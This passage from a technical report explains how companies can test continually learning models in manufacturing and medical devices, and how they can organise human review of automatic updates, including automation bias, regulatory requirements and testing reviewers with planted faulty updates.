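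For the moulding machine, the blocks could be periods with different suppliers. If the model does well on one supplier's plastic only when that period comes last, it is forgetting. Rotation never puts the fourth block immediately before the third, but adding a few random orders helps to fill such gaps. Some orders are physically impossible. For example, wear on a mould cannot decrease until someone repairs or replaces it.

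### Relations that must hold between runs

Often nobody knows exactly which version a run should produce, but engineers can still say how two runs should relate. Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 for machine learning, including some that involve reordering data or adding training samples. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes relations between data sets collected close together in time, which should normally have similar characteristics.

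For learning runs on the moulding machine, useful relations include these:

- If the system retrains from scratch, shuffling the records within one night's batch should leave the candidate almost unchanged.
- If a network fault delivers the same file twice, the result should match a run in which it arrived once.
- If engineers convert every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the final settings should be equivalent.
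- If the system restarts after a day without new data, the live version should be the same as before.

Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs may differ slightly even with nothing changed. Engineers should first repeat the unchanged run several times to find out how much variation is normal. A relation must also hold for the particular design. If a system deliberately gives recent data more weight, shuffling whole months should change its result, so a difference isn't a fault.

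### Long runs that look for slow movement

Some failures appear only after hundreds of updates. A useful test keeps the simulated process steady for three years, or 1,095 nightly updates, so that nothing in the process requires the model to change. If noise moves the model's temperature setting by a random step of typically 0.05 °C each night, the setting will typically be about 0.3 °C from its starting point after a month and 1.7 °C after three years. A small bias eventually moves it further. If every update adds 0.005 °C in the same direction, the setting moves only 0.15 °C in a month but reaches the 5 °C limit after 1,000 updates. Repeating the run with different noise helps to distinguish bias from noise, because random steps largely cancel out in the average over many runs, while a bias remains.

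A steady process can be difficult for a learning system. Jacklin explains that when a controller is close to the best setting, its adjustments become so small that the algorithm may relate them to measurement noise, and the learning can diverge. Engineers can switch off learning while the error is low, or add small deliberate disturbances that give the algorithm something to learn from but make control less precise. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) shows a case in which a learned parameter grows without bound while the control signal stays within bounds. A long test run should therefore record the model's internal parameters as well as its outputs, because the outputs may look normal until late in the run.

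### Measuring forgetting

Backward transfer measures how later learning affects performance on earlier data. If A(j,i) is the model's accuracy on test data from period i after it has learned from period j, then after k periods

backward transfer = [Σ (A(k,i) − A(i,i))] / (k − 1), summed over i = 1 to k − 1.

Suppose a vial-inspection model learns three types of glass in turn. Its accuracy on the first type is 96% just after learning it and 90% after learning all three. On the second, it falls from 95% to 94%. Backward transfer is (−6 − 1)/2, or −3.5 percentage points. A negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive one means that later learning improved performance on the earlier data. Like retention, backward transfer is an average, so the 6-point loss on the first type of glass can't be seen from this figure alone.

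This formula uses only the results at the end of each period. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every training step and found that performance on earlier tasks often collapsed at the start of a new one, then partly recovered. They call this the stability gap. It appeared even with experience replay, a common method that mixes stored old examples into the training data.

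In one experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks. Its average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9% at the end. De Lange and colleagues then took the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step after the network had learned it:

minimum accuracy = [Σ minₙ A(i,n)] / (k − 1), summed over the k − 1 earlier tasks, where n runs over all the later training steps.

The result was 0.5%, though the low points for different tasks may have come at different moments. Testing only every 1,000 steps raised the figure to 3.6%, because it missed some of the deepest falls. Learning entirely new kinds of image is much harsher than adjusting to a new batch of plastic. In a separate experiment with rotated digits, the gap grew as tasks became less similar.

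The stability gap matters most for a system that updates its live model with every data point, since it may use any intermediate state to make a decision. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the data stream could cause such a collapse by suddenly changing the data. A system that releases only finished and checked versions is largely protected, provided that the software discards the half-trained model and keeps the last released version when an abort trigger interrupts training. Learning runs should include stops at awkward moments to confirm that the software does this.

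### Counting answers that an update breaks

An update can raise accuracy and still break many answers that used to be right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is

number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / number of all cases.

They measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One method gave extra weight in training to photographs the old model had classified correctly. The error rate fell from 30.24% to 29.34%, yet 5.72% of all photographs went from right to wrong. For 10,000 photographs, this gives:

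| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 6,404 | 572 |
| Old version wrong | 662 | 2,362 |

The update corrects 662 wrong answers and makes 572 correct ones wrong, which raises accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Those 572 are about one in twelve of the answers the old version got right. Such errors are a nuisance in a photo collection, but in a heart monitor some could be missed dangerous rhythms that the old version detected, so the company needs to examine which answers changed as well as how many.

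Much of this comes from chance in training. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Full retraining can therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones even if the data have barely changed, although it makes recovery from faulty data easier.

Yan and colleagues reduced the rate of new errors to 2.35% by penalising differences from the old model, with a larger penalty where the old model was right. The overall error rate was 30.47%, slightly higher than the old model's. Combining several networks in both the old and new versions cut the rate of new errors to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters. A company may well accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer new errors where users have learned to rely on the old answers.

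### How many runs are enough

If a fraction p of all possible runs would fail, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, the chance that 59 runs all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if 59 runs all pass, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 passing runs. If it allows one failed run, it needs 93 runs in total for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit.

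These figures apply to whole runs, not to individual versions or parts. If each run covers a year, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost one failure a year in a company with 100 machines. The computing is manageable for a small model: if each nightly update takes a minute, a one-year run takes about six hours, and 299 runs would occupy 20 computers for just under four days. For a large neural network that needs hours for each update, 299 one-year runs would be impractical, and the company would have to use shorter runs, which can miss slow movement.

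The calculation also requires independent runs, and splitting one history into pieces doesn't produce them. Suppose a company divides five years of records into 60 monthly runs and all of them pass. The months share the same machine and often the same mould, and the plastic came from only three suppliers. If a failure depends on the supplier's plastic, the company has in effect made three runs. With n independent runs and no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three runs. Overlapping periods are even less independent, because they count the same days several times.

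Simulated runs can be independent if each one draws its own noise, wear rate and supplier changes. But the result holds only for the range of conditions the simulator draws from. If wear never exceeds 1 °C a month in the simulation, 299 successful runs provide no statistical evidence about wear of 2 °C a month. Rare conditions need runs of their own. If the special grade of plastic appears in 5% of runs, 59 runs will include it about three times, so a separate claim about that grade needs 59 runs that include it.

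If a run fails and engineers change the procedure, the count starts again with new data streams. Rerunning the same 59 streams until they all pass would be another form of test-set reuse.

### What aviation research tried and left unsolved

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have studied these problems for aircraft controllers that learn in flight, partly because such a controller might help a pilot land a damaged plane. Jacklin reported in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any of these controllers for use in national airspace, except those that choose among settings fixed in advance. Nguyen reported in 2018 that commercial airspace still had no certified adaptive flight control software.

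**Simulation** was the usual approach. In the method Jacklin describes, engineers choose a few values for each parameter and simulate every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 125 runs, but ten parameters need almost 10 million. NASA's RASCLE tool reduces the work by searching in the direction where stability falls fastest. This is a good way to find failures, and a company could search for damaging data streams in a similar way. But runs chosen this way aren't a random sample, so they don't count towards the 59 or 299. Nguyen adds that simulations may reveal problems but can never prove there are none.

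**Mathematical proof** can cover infinitely many cases at once. Engineers usually look for a quantity, similar to energy, that is positive whenever the aircraft is away from its intended state and never increases with time. If they find one, the controller is stable. But the proof needs a mathematical description of the aircraft, which damage can change, and it doesn't guarantee how quickly the controller learns. Jacklin also doubts that officials will rely on proofs that only specialists understand. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) formally verifies one adaptive method with an algebra tool, using templates for the assumptions and the guarantees. This is progress for that method, but the guarantees hold only if the assumptions are true.

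**Monitoring in flight** was a third approach. NASA's Confidence Tool estimates how reliable a network's output is while the network learns. On the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle, engineers added small test signals to the controls and used the response to calculate how far the system was from instability. The results agreed well with the simulation.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the FAA (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), concluded that the range of states a system can learn is too large for testing alone. It found that engineers had no way to divide those states into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, so that testing one member of a group would count for the rest. It also found no equivalent of structural coverage to measure how much they had tested.

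They proposed restricting the system first and testing it afterwards. Each learned parameter stays within a range that engineers can verify, the system learns only when its inputs contain useful information, and a fallback takes over if a parameter leaves its range. They worked this out for one example controller but lacked the resources to finish part of the analysis. A small controlled space in a factory likewise reduces what the tests have to cover.

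Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* proposes using the Simplex design on undamaged aircraft, so that a certified controller takes over when the adaptive one reaches a safety boundary. Damaged aircraft remain a hard case because that boundary may no longer apply. The system would then have to remove it, but Rushby considers it impossible to certify an automatic switch for this. A company can face a milder version of the problem if its fallback assumes the old conditions, because a large unexpected change may make the fallback invalid just when learning would help most.

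Aviation certification often aims for less than one failure in a billion. Testing alone would take about 3 billion independent runs without a failure to support that. Most factories can stop the process and inspect the product, so they can accept a much higher failure rate in the learning itself, and 299 runs are at least possible.

### Recent tests of continual learning

Researchers usually test continual learning by updating a model and then scoring it on all the test data so far, as *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) explains. A good score after an update doesn't prove that the system has learned anything, because a capable static model might have done equally well. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore requires that the system start well below the best possible score, that the cases share a pattern it can discover, and that earlier cases provide information that helps with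 later ones. A company should check its own test runs against these conditions. A simulated year without any change is a good test for unwanted movement, but it provides no evidence that the system can follow a real change.

*MedEvoEval* (2026) offers a useful design for testing simulated doctors, AI agents that save notes on past cases and consult them later. Two groups handled the same sequence of 500 records, but only one could retrieve its saved notes. The researchers compared the groups before, during and after an update period. They also gave 450 records to both the agent's final state and the state saved at the original stage, which isolates the effect of later updates on earlier cases.

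The comparison group matters because scores can fall for other reasons. In another part of the study, all four groups had a lower average score in the last fifth of the sequence than in the first. In one group, the average fell from 0.487 to 0.384. This drop alone doesn't show that the agents got worse, since the later cases may have been harder.

The three measures in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* address the same problem for medical devices. FDA researchers tested them on a network that detected disease in X-ray images. They trained an initial version and updated it four times as the mix of patients and X-ray equipment changed, with 300 test patients at each step and 25 repetitions.

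When one population gradually replaced another, the network learned roughly as much as the new data required and retained its earlier performance. In a second experiment, the researchers froze everything except the final layer after the initial training. Retention remained fairly stable, but overall performance gradually fell because the network could no longer learn enough. A third experiment moved through three populations more quickly. Performance was highest at the step where the new data was least challenging, so the high score came more from easier data than from a better model.

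The study shows that the measures can explain a change in performance, but it offers little assurance about long-term use because four updates are too few to reveal slow changes. Even if 25 independent runs all passed, that would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 11%.

### Retesting while the system is in use

The first set of runs can become outdated in the same way as a model. Müller and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the model's path and retesting, focusing on changes that build up over several versions.

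The review should compare the real path with the paths in the tests. Suppose the moulding model never moved more than 2.5 °C from the reference version in any six-month period of the test runs, but has moved 3.8 °C in its first six months of use. The model is still within the 5 °C limit and no trigger has fired, but the plant is operating under conditions that the test runs did not cover. The company should find out what those conditions are and add them to the coverage table.

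For the retest, engineers replay the latest months of data and run more simulations starting from the current live version, since tests that start from the reference version may be a poor guide to how a much-changed model will change next. They should also inject a fault into a copy of the system to check that the fallback works and the message reaches the person on duty.

It is better to schedule retests after a fixed number of updates than at fixed dates, because a model that updates every night goes through about 90 versions in three months, while one that updates every month goes through three. The company can also retest early when the model has used half of its permitted movement. For a US medical device, the company can sensibly describe the retests to FDA in the modification protocol of its predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

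A change to the update software requires new runs immediately, even if the live model stays the same. Many developers don't seem to test such changes systematically. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) found regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before, in only a third of the machine-learning projects it examined. One of these projects, Nupic, runs a set of standard experiments after every change and compares prediction accuracy with fixed thresholds. A company could likewise repeat a small selection of its learning runs after every change, and all 59 or 299 before it puts the new update software into use.

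## Arranging human oversight of automatic updates

Learning runs cover only the conditions that engineers thought of, so a company also relies on people to notice what the tests missed. "Human oversight" can mean three quite different jobs:

| Job | Question | Evidence | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging outputs | Is this result right for this case? | The case and the model's result | Seconds or minutes |
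| Approving versions | Should the candidate replace the live version? | Test results and changed answers | Hours |
| Reviewing the adaptive learning path | Where has the learning taken the model? | Months of versions, results and stops | Days |

An operator who decides whether to use the temperature that the moulding model proposes for a batch can't tell from that output whether the latest update made the model worse for another grade of plastic. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui et al., 2025) describes three ways for people to work with AI: the AI recommends and a person decides, both analyse the data together, or a person overrides the AI. All three are ways of handling outputs. For retraining, the paper calls for ordinary change control, with approval before the new version goes into use.

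People who judge outputs one at a time can miss an error that shows up only across many of them, as happened with a fault-grading tool that Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. The tool had learned at a sterile site to look for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site it didn't find them, so it graded every fault low or medium. The quality team approved each grade, and the error appeared only when a periodic review compared several months of grades by site. If one fault in ten normally deserves a high grade, ten faults in a row without one would happen by chance 35% of the time, but 40 in a row only 1.5% of the time. Someone who sees all 40 together therefore has a reason to question the grades that someone approving them singly would not. This is one consultant's account of one client, and the tool did not update itself. The same problem would be harder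 to spot in a system that does, because the grades could shift a little with each version.

When staff review the outputs of a system that keeps learning, they also affect later versions, because the software may treat an approval as a training label. If a model grades 1,000 faults and gets 50 wrong, and staff correct 40 of the errors, the other 10 enter the training data as confirmed grades. If staff correct only 10, 40 wrong grades enter the data.

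### How much review a company can afford

Suppose a company has 40 models that each update once a week, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes per update. Approving every update takes 20 hours a week, or half of one person's working time. If the models update every night, approval takes 140 hours a week, the work of three and a half people. A reviewer with only five hours a week for the weekly updates would have seven and a half minutes for each, and would probably approve whatever the release check had passed.

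The company can reduce the review workload by having people approve only exceptions (updates that the software flags as unusual), or by letting all updates through and reviewing them periodically. The hours in the table assume that the software flags one update in ten, that a flagged update takes an hour to review, and that a quarterly review takes three hours per model.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Main weakness | Where it fits |
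|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | 20 | Attention may fade because nearly all updates are sound | Severe or hidden harm, few updates |
| Approve exceptions | 4 | Nobody examines a bad update that the software doesn't flag | Moderate harm, well-tested release check |
| Periodic review only | 9 | A bad version can stay live for three months | Minor harm that staff can easily reverse |

If a person must approve every update, the system is static, so this is the only one of the three arrangements that draft Annex 22 would allow for critical uses. Each change would count as manual under FDA's device rules.

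Full approval, in which a reviewer examines every update, catches more bad updates than reviewing only those the software flags, but only if the reviewer stays alert. Suppose 1% of updates are bad, which is about 21 of the 2,080 in a year. A reviewer who examines every update and catches 85% of the bad ones misses about three. If the software flags 80% of the bad updates and the reviewer catches 85% of those, about seven go live. But a reviewer who examines every update may become less alert because 99 of every 100 are fine. If their catch rate falls to 65%, full approval also misses about seven.

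Spot checks reveal few of the bad updates that the flagging software misses. In this example, the software fails to flag about four bad updates a year. A reviewer who also examined two random unflagged updates a week would come across one of them about once every four years.

Periodic review works better alongside the other two arrangements than in place of them, because nobody can see slow movement in a single update. Approving exceptions and reviewing every model each quarter takes 13 hours a week, which is less than approving every update. A company can also use different arrangements for different models, such as full approval for one that sets drug doses and periodic review for one that forecasts warehouse space.

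### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only that accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2% can do little except agree. To make a real decision, the reviewer needs to know what changed, for which cases, compared with which versions, and how certain the figures are. For the heart monitor, a results sheet could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Patients and comparison | Recordings | Only candidate right | Only earlier version right | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
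|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, against live version | 2,000 | 62 | 38 | +1.2 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| All, against reference version | 2,000 | 95 | 65 | +1.5 | +0.3 to +2.7 |
| Pacemaker, against live version | 200 | 6 | 14 | −4.0 | −8.3 to +0.3 |
| Pacemaker, against reference version | 200 | 9 | 21 | −6.0 | −11.3 to −0.7 |

Most people would approve the update based on the first two rows. The third row suggests a loss for patients with pacemakers, but its interval includes zero, so a hurried reviewer could attribute the loss to chance. The fourth row shows that accuracy for these patients has fallen since the last full validation. A cardiologist should then read the 21 recordings that only the reference version got right. If most of them show dangerous rhythms, the reviewer should reject the update despite its better average.

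The sheet should also state which data the candidate learned from, which data the software excluded, how much of its permitted change the model has used, and how many candidates have failed since the last release. As in a parallel run, the software should hide its verdict until the reviewer has written down a judgement.

Those reviewing the adaptive learning path should see the same figures plotted over time, with one point per version and a separate line for each important group. The chart should also show stops, rejected candidates and staff overrides, because a rise in overrides after a particular version may be the first sign that users have noticed something wrong.

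### Comparing feature importance between versions

Müller and colleagues suggest using SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to compare which inputs matter in successive versions of a model. This method takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. Averaging the size of these shares over many cases gives a ranking of the inputs. If an input that used to rank near the top no longer matters, staff should find out why, as the cause may be a disconnected sensor. A slight change in order among the same top five inputs is less concerning.

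Draft Annex 22 also calls for such methods, where applicable, when a company tests a critical model, and makes a review of the features part of approving the test results. But a reviewer can't rely on the ranking to reveal a bad update. Suppose the moulding model sets the temperature to

210 + 2m + v

where m and v measure how far a batch's moisture and viscosity are from normal. Both average zero and vary independently. The SHAP shares are then simply 2m and v, and moisture ranks first. Now consider three possible updates:

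- The new version uses 210 − 2m + v. The shares have the same size as before, so the ranking doesn't change. But for a batch with m = 1 and v = 0, the setting drops from 212 to 208 °C.
- The new version uses 213 + 2m + v. Every batch is now 3 °C hotter, yet all the SHAP shares stay the same, because they measure differences from the model's own average.
- The plant has two moisture sensors that always agree, and the new version uses both equally instead of only the first. Every setting stays the same, but in a common way of calculating SHAP, the first sensor loses half its importance and the second appears from nowhere.

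The ranking therefore misses two important changes and flags an unimportant one. A chart of the direction of each input's effect would show the reversal in the first update, and a comparison of average settings would show the shift in the second. The ranking also averages over all patients, so if an input's role changes only for the 10% with pacemakers, its overall importance changes by only a tenth as much.

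*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently make people less likely to accept wrong AI advice and occasionally increase their trust in it. The company should therefore use SHAP explanations to find questions about an update, but base approval on direct comparisons of what the current and updated versions do.

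### Automation bias and loss of skill

The tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

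| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experimenters had invented the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't predict the error rate with a real product. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found an effect in the same direction. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what the participants achieved without help.

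A smaller randomised experiment from 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among residents with more training (odds ratio 0.09), but this estimate is very uncertain because the experiment had only about 20 residents.

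People can also lose skills that they no longer use. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline. The result suggests that manual operation may become a less reliable fallback once people are used to working with a learning system.

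All these studies concern outputs, and evidence on how well people judge whole updates seems to be missing. A reviewer who sees a candidate update marked "release check passed" is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees a suggested rating, so automation bias very probably has some effect here too. The effect may well be stronger, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and a new version is much harder to verify than one mammogram.

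### Updates that improve the model but not the team

Research on updates has looked mostly at the people who use a model and less at those who approve it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, explain that an update that raises accuracy can still harm the team, because the new version may make mistakes where users have learned to trust the old one.

In an example with invented numbers, the old version of the dental program makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, all on teeth with fillings. Dentists have learned this, so they check those images themselves and correct 80 of the mistakes. An update cuts the program's mistakes to 60, half on teeth with fillings and half on other teeth. The dentists still check only the teeth with fillings and correct 24 mistakes there. The update reduces the program's mistakes by 40%, but the number that remain after the dentists' checks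 rises by 80%, from 20 to 36.

Bansal and colleagues tested learning algorithms on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the resulting updates were not compatible with users' experience. To address this, they penalise new errors during retraining, much as Yan and colleagues do. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because an error matters less to someone who has never relied on the model for that kind of case. In one of its tests, this improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% to 60%, depending on the user.

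A person approving a new version should ask what its users will have to relearn. If the version makes new mistakes in an area where users trust the program, the company can reject the update, or release it and warn users where to check its output more carefully. Such warnings work only if they are rare, because a dentist can't relearn a program's weaknesses every day. This is a reason to release updates less often than the system trains, even when every candidate version passes its tests.

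### What the rules require of reviewers

Draft Annex 22 allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Clause 3.3 then requires the company to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use, and to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of the review. The company may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model.

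The reviewer thus becomes part of the process that the company must control, as a person who inspects vials by eye would be. Bhandari considers this harder than testing the software, since most teams have much less practice in showing that a person reviews consistently. One simple check is to give a reviewer the same 50 cases twice, a few months apart. If the reviewer reaches a different decision on 10 of them, chance plays a considerable part in the approvals.

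Both clauses concern people who judge the outputs of static models. Their reasoning also applies to someone who approves automatic updates, although the clauses themselves strictly do not. If a company accepts a weaker release check because a person reviews each candidate update, it needs evidence that the person can detect a bad one.

The EU AI Act addresses oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14. As the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

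- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't mention adaptiveness, so a provider could meet most of these points by offering a good screen for judging outputs, without any way to compare versions of the system. The duty to enable people to detect unexpected performance is the best legal basis for reviewing how the system changes as it learns, because some unexpected performance shows up only over months.

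*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems). Providers must enable awareness of the bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has seven minutes per update. Deployers decide the time and staffing for reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

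In the United States, the FDA took a strict line on medicines in an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab. BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that the company had used AI to write procedures, product specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. When inspectors asked why the company had not validated its process, staff replied that the AI agent had never identified the requirement.

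The letter, quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Taken literally, this could rule out any AI agent that acts alone, but the case was about documents, and the letter doesn't specify how much review is enough. National Law Review suggests that less review could be needed as the tool's validated reliability rises. Until FDA settles the point, a US medicines maker that lets updates go live without human approval is taking a legal risk.

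### Testing reviewers with planted bad updates

A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has completed a course and that a stop button exists, but not whether the reviewer would press it at the right time. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and resource-intensive experiments. Müller and colleagues also want companies to keep verifying that oversight works, for example by evaluating a representative set of scenarios afterwards.

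A company can test the reviewers who approve new versions by planting bad updates among the real ones. Engineers prepare candidates with known faults, such as one trained on swapped labels, one that performs worse for a single subgroup and one that no longer detects a rare defect. The reviewer receives them with the usual results sheet and doesn't know which ones are planted. The release software blocks the planted updates by hash, so they can't go live even if the reviewer approves them.

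If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted updates, the catch rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 97%, so a company that requires 80% can't tell whether the reviewer meets the standard. If the reviewer catches 85 of 100, the interval narrows to about 76% to 91%, which still includes 80%. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 83%, so a small test can't prove that a reviewer is excellent, though it can expose a very poor one.

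Which three updates the reviewer missed may be more informative than the rate. If all three were among the five planted updates that harmed only one subgroup, the reviewer caught two of those five, and the results sheet probably needs better subgroup figures. The company also has to count how many sound updates the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted updates.

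The planted updates should be rare, because a reviewer who meets one in every ten candidates will look for them and may do better than in ordinary work. Twenty spread over a year of 2,080 updates make up about 1%, which keeps the conditions realistic, but the result takes a year. A practical compromise is to test reviewers with frequent planted updates before they take on the job and with rare ones afterwards.

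A second reviewer should work from different evidence than the first, such as the changed cases themselves, because two people who read the same sheet tend to overlook the same things. If two reviewers each miss 15% of bad updates independently, both will miss only about 2%, but the share is likely to be higher when they rely on the same evidence. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

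The company should test people in the other two jobs separately. It can plant wrong outputs among an operator's cases, much as Dratsch and colleagues did. For the people who review the adaptive learning path, engineers can prepare six months of invented history in which each update looks harmless but accuracy slowly falls for one group. A reviewer who does well with planted updates may still miss the decline, because no single version is clearly bad.

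### Authority, independence and training

Automatic triggers stop the learning without human action, but people will sometimes see a problem that no trigger covers. Because a short pause in learning does little harm, the engineer on shift should be able to stop updates at once, without asking a manager or proving a fault first. If nobody responds to a flagged update by its deadline, the software should keep the live version in place, so that updates don't go live just because reviewers were busy or on holiday.

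Romero-Obon and colleagues recommend access rights that depend on a person's role and qualifications, with a log of every decision and override. For automatic updates, the engineer who built the update software shouldn't approve the versions it produces, and nobody should be able to both approve a version and change the release check it had to pass.

Production pressure is harder to control with access rights. If an update is expected to raise output by 5% and the reviewer's manager has a bonus that depends on output, the reviewer will find it easier to approve the update than to explain a refusal. Medicines makers already have a quality unit with the authority to reject materials and procedures, and that unit should also approve versions. The company should also look at the approval record. If a reviewer has approved 500 updates in a row, the updates may all have been good, and only planted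 faulty updates can show whether the reviewer was checking.

Müller and colleagues want training to cover how a learning model normally changes and what happens when it reaches its limits. They also suggest collecting such experience in a knowledge base during operation. Old planted updates would be useful additions, because they show reviewers what they missed and which figure would have revealed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support when they are also trained in how AI works, though that work again concerns AI outputs rather than model updates.

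Operators also need practice without the model. At the moulding machine, they could set the temperature themselves for one shift a month, within the validated range, while the software records the temperature it would have set but doesn't display it. This keeps the manual fallback usable and adds some data on settings the model would not have used.

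## What systems in use have shown

Few regulated systems learn while in use, and fewer have published results. In medicines manufacturing, the fullest account is by Müller and colleagues, who describe their own project on a production line for plastic syringes. There is better evidence for insulin pumps that adapt to the wearer, because researchers have tested them in trials with hundreds of patients. For most other medical devices, public records show how many makers have permission to update their software but contain little about how the updates turned out.

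### The syringe line

The line runs day and night and produces syringes that companies fill with a drug before selling them. The syringes are made of cycloolefin plastics, which keep out moisture and oxygen and react very little with the drug, so it keeps for a long time. An injection-moulding machine forms the parts, and carriers take them through further processing and several automatic inspection stations. The line then packs the syringes into tubs and seals them.

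Before the project, the line sometimes produced a lot of scrap. Operators stopped the machine for a few minutes, changed settings on its panel based on their own experience, and restarted it.

Those choices are difficult because the same settings don't always give the same result. A machine behaves slightly differently in its sixtieth month than in its first. When engineers replace a worn part, the other parts stay worn, so the mix of old and new parts keeps changing. The plastic also varies by supplier and batch within its permitted range, as does an additive often mixed into it.

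These changes happen at very different speeds. Wear over 60 months is slow enough for people to retrain a model by hand, while a new batch of plastic can alter the process within a shift. Müller and colleagues don't report how quickly a frozen model lost accuracy on this line, so the case illustrates why a company might want a model that keeps learning in use, but it doesn't show that this company needed one.

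The software consists of several pipelines, each with several machine-learning models. They take in hundreds of rapidly changing measurements from the machine and learn which states it passes through and how it moves between them. The software uses this to work out a change to the settings that should improve the current situation. The latest qualified version uses new data to make a recommendation, and the training software uses the same data to prepare the next version.

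Every recommendation must fall within ranges the company has already validated and registered. If it does, the software either shows it to a person or, in what the article calls closed-loop mode, writes it directly to the machine's controller. Separate automation enforces the same ranges, and alarms warn the operator when a critical parameter or quality attribute deviates.

The company retrains the model most often at the beginning and whenever it introduces a new material supplier, because conditions are then most unfamiliar. Frequent retraining makes sense for learning at these times, but it complicates control because the model changes fastest when the company has the least evidence about how it should behave. The article gives no retraining interval.

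### From advice to automatic updates

The project gives the software more freedom in four stages, the last of which is only planned:

| Project stage | Who changes the machine's settings | How the model is updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice in parallel | The process expert, who can look at the recommendations | Learning begins at installation |
| 2. A person in the loop | A qualified person accepts or declines each recommendation | Staff can see what changed between versions and follow quality figures |
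| 3. Adaptive within limits | Not specified separately | An automatic procedure compares new versions with past ones |
| 4. Planned | Not specified separately | Fully closed-loop retraining |

The first stage let the team estimate the economic benefit before paying for full validation. The company still had to qualify the data connection, because reading so much data from the machine's controllers adds load to the network and could disturb other systems, such as the one that tracks each product.

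In the second stage, the company validates a set of quality criteria and rules for when the model may be used. Exactly one rule should apply to any situation, to avoid gaps and conflicts. The software sends trends in the quality figures to the staff responsible for it. The company must also define who may accept a recommendation and show that this person can judge it.

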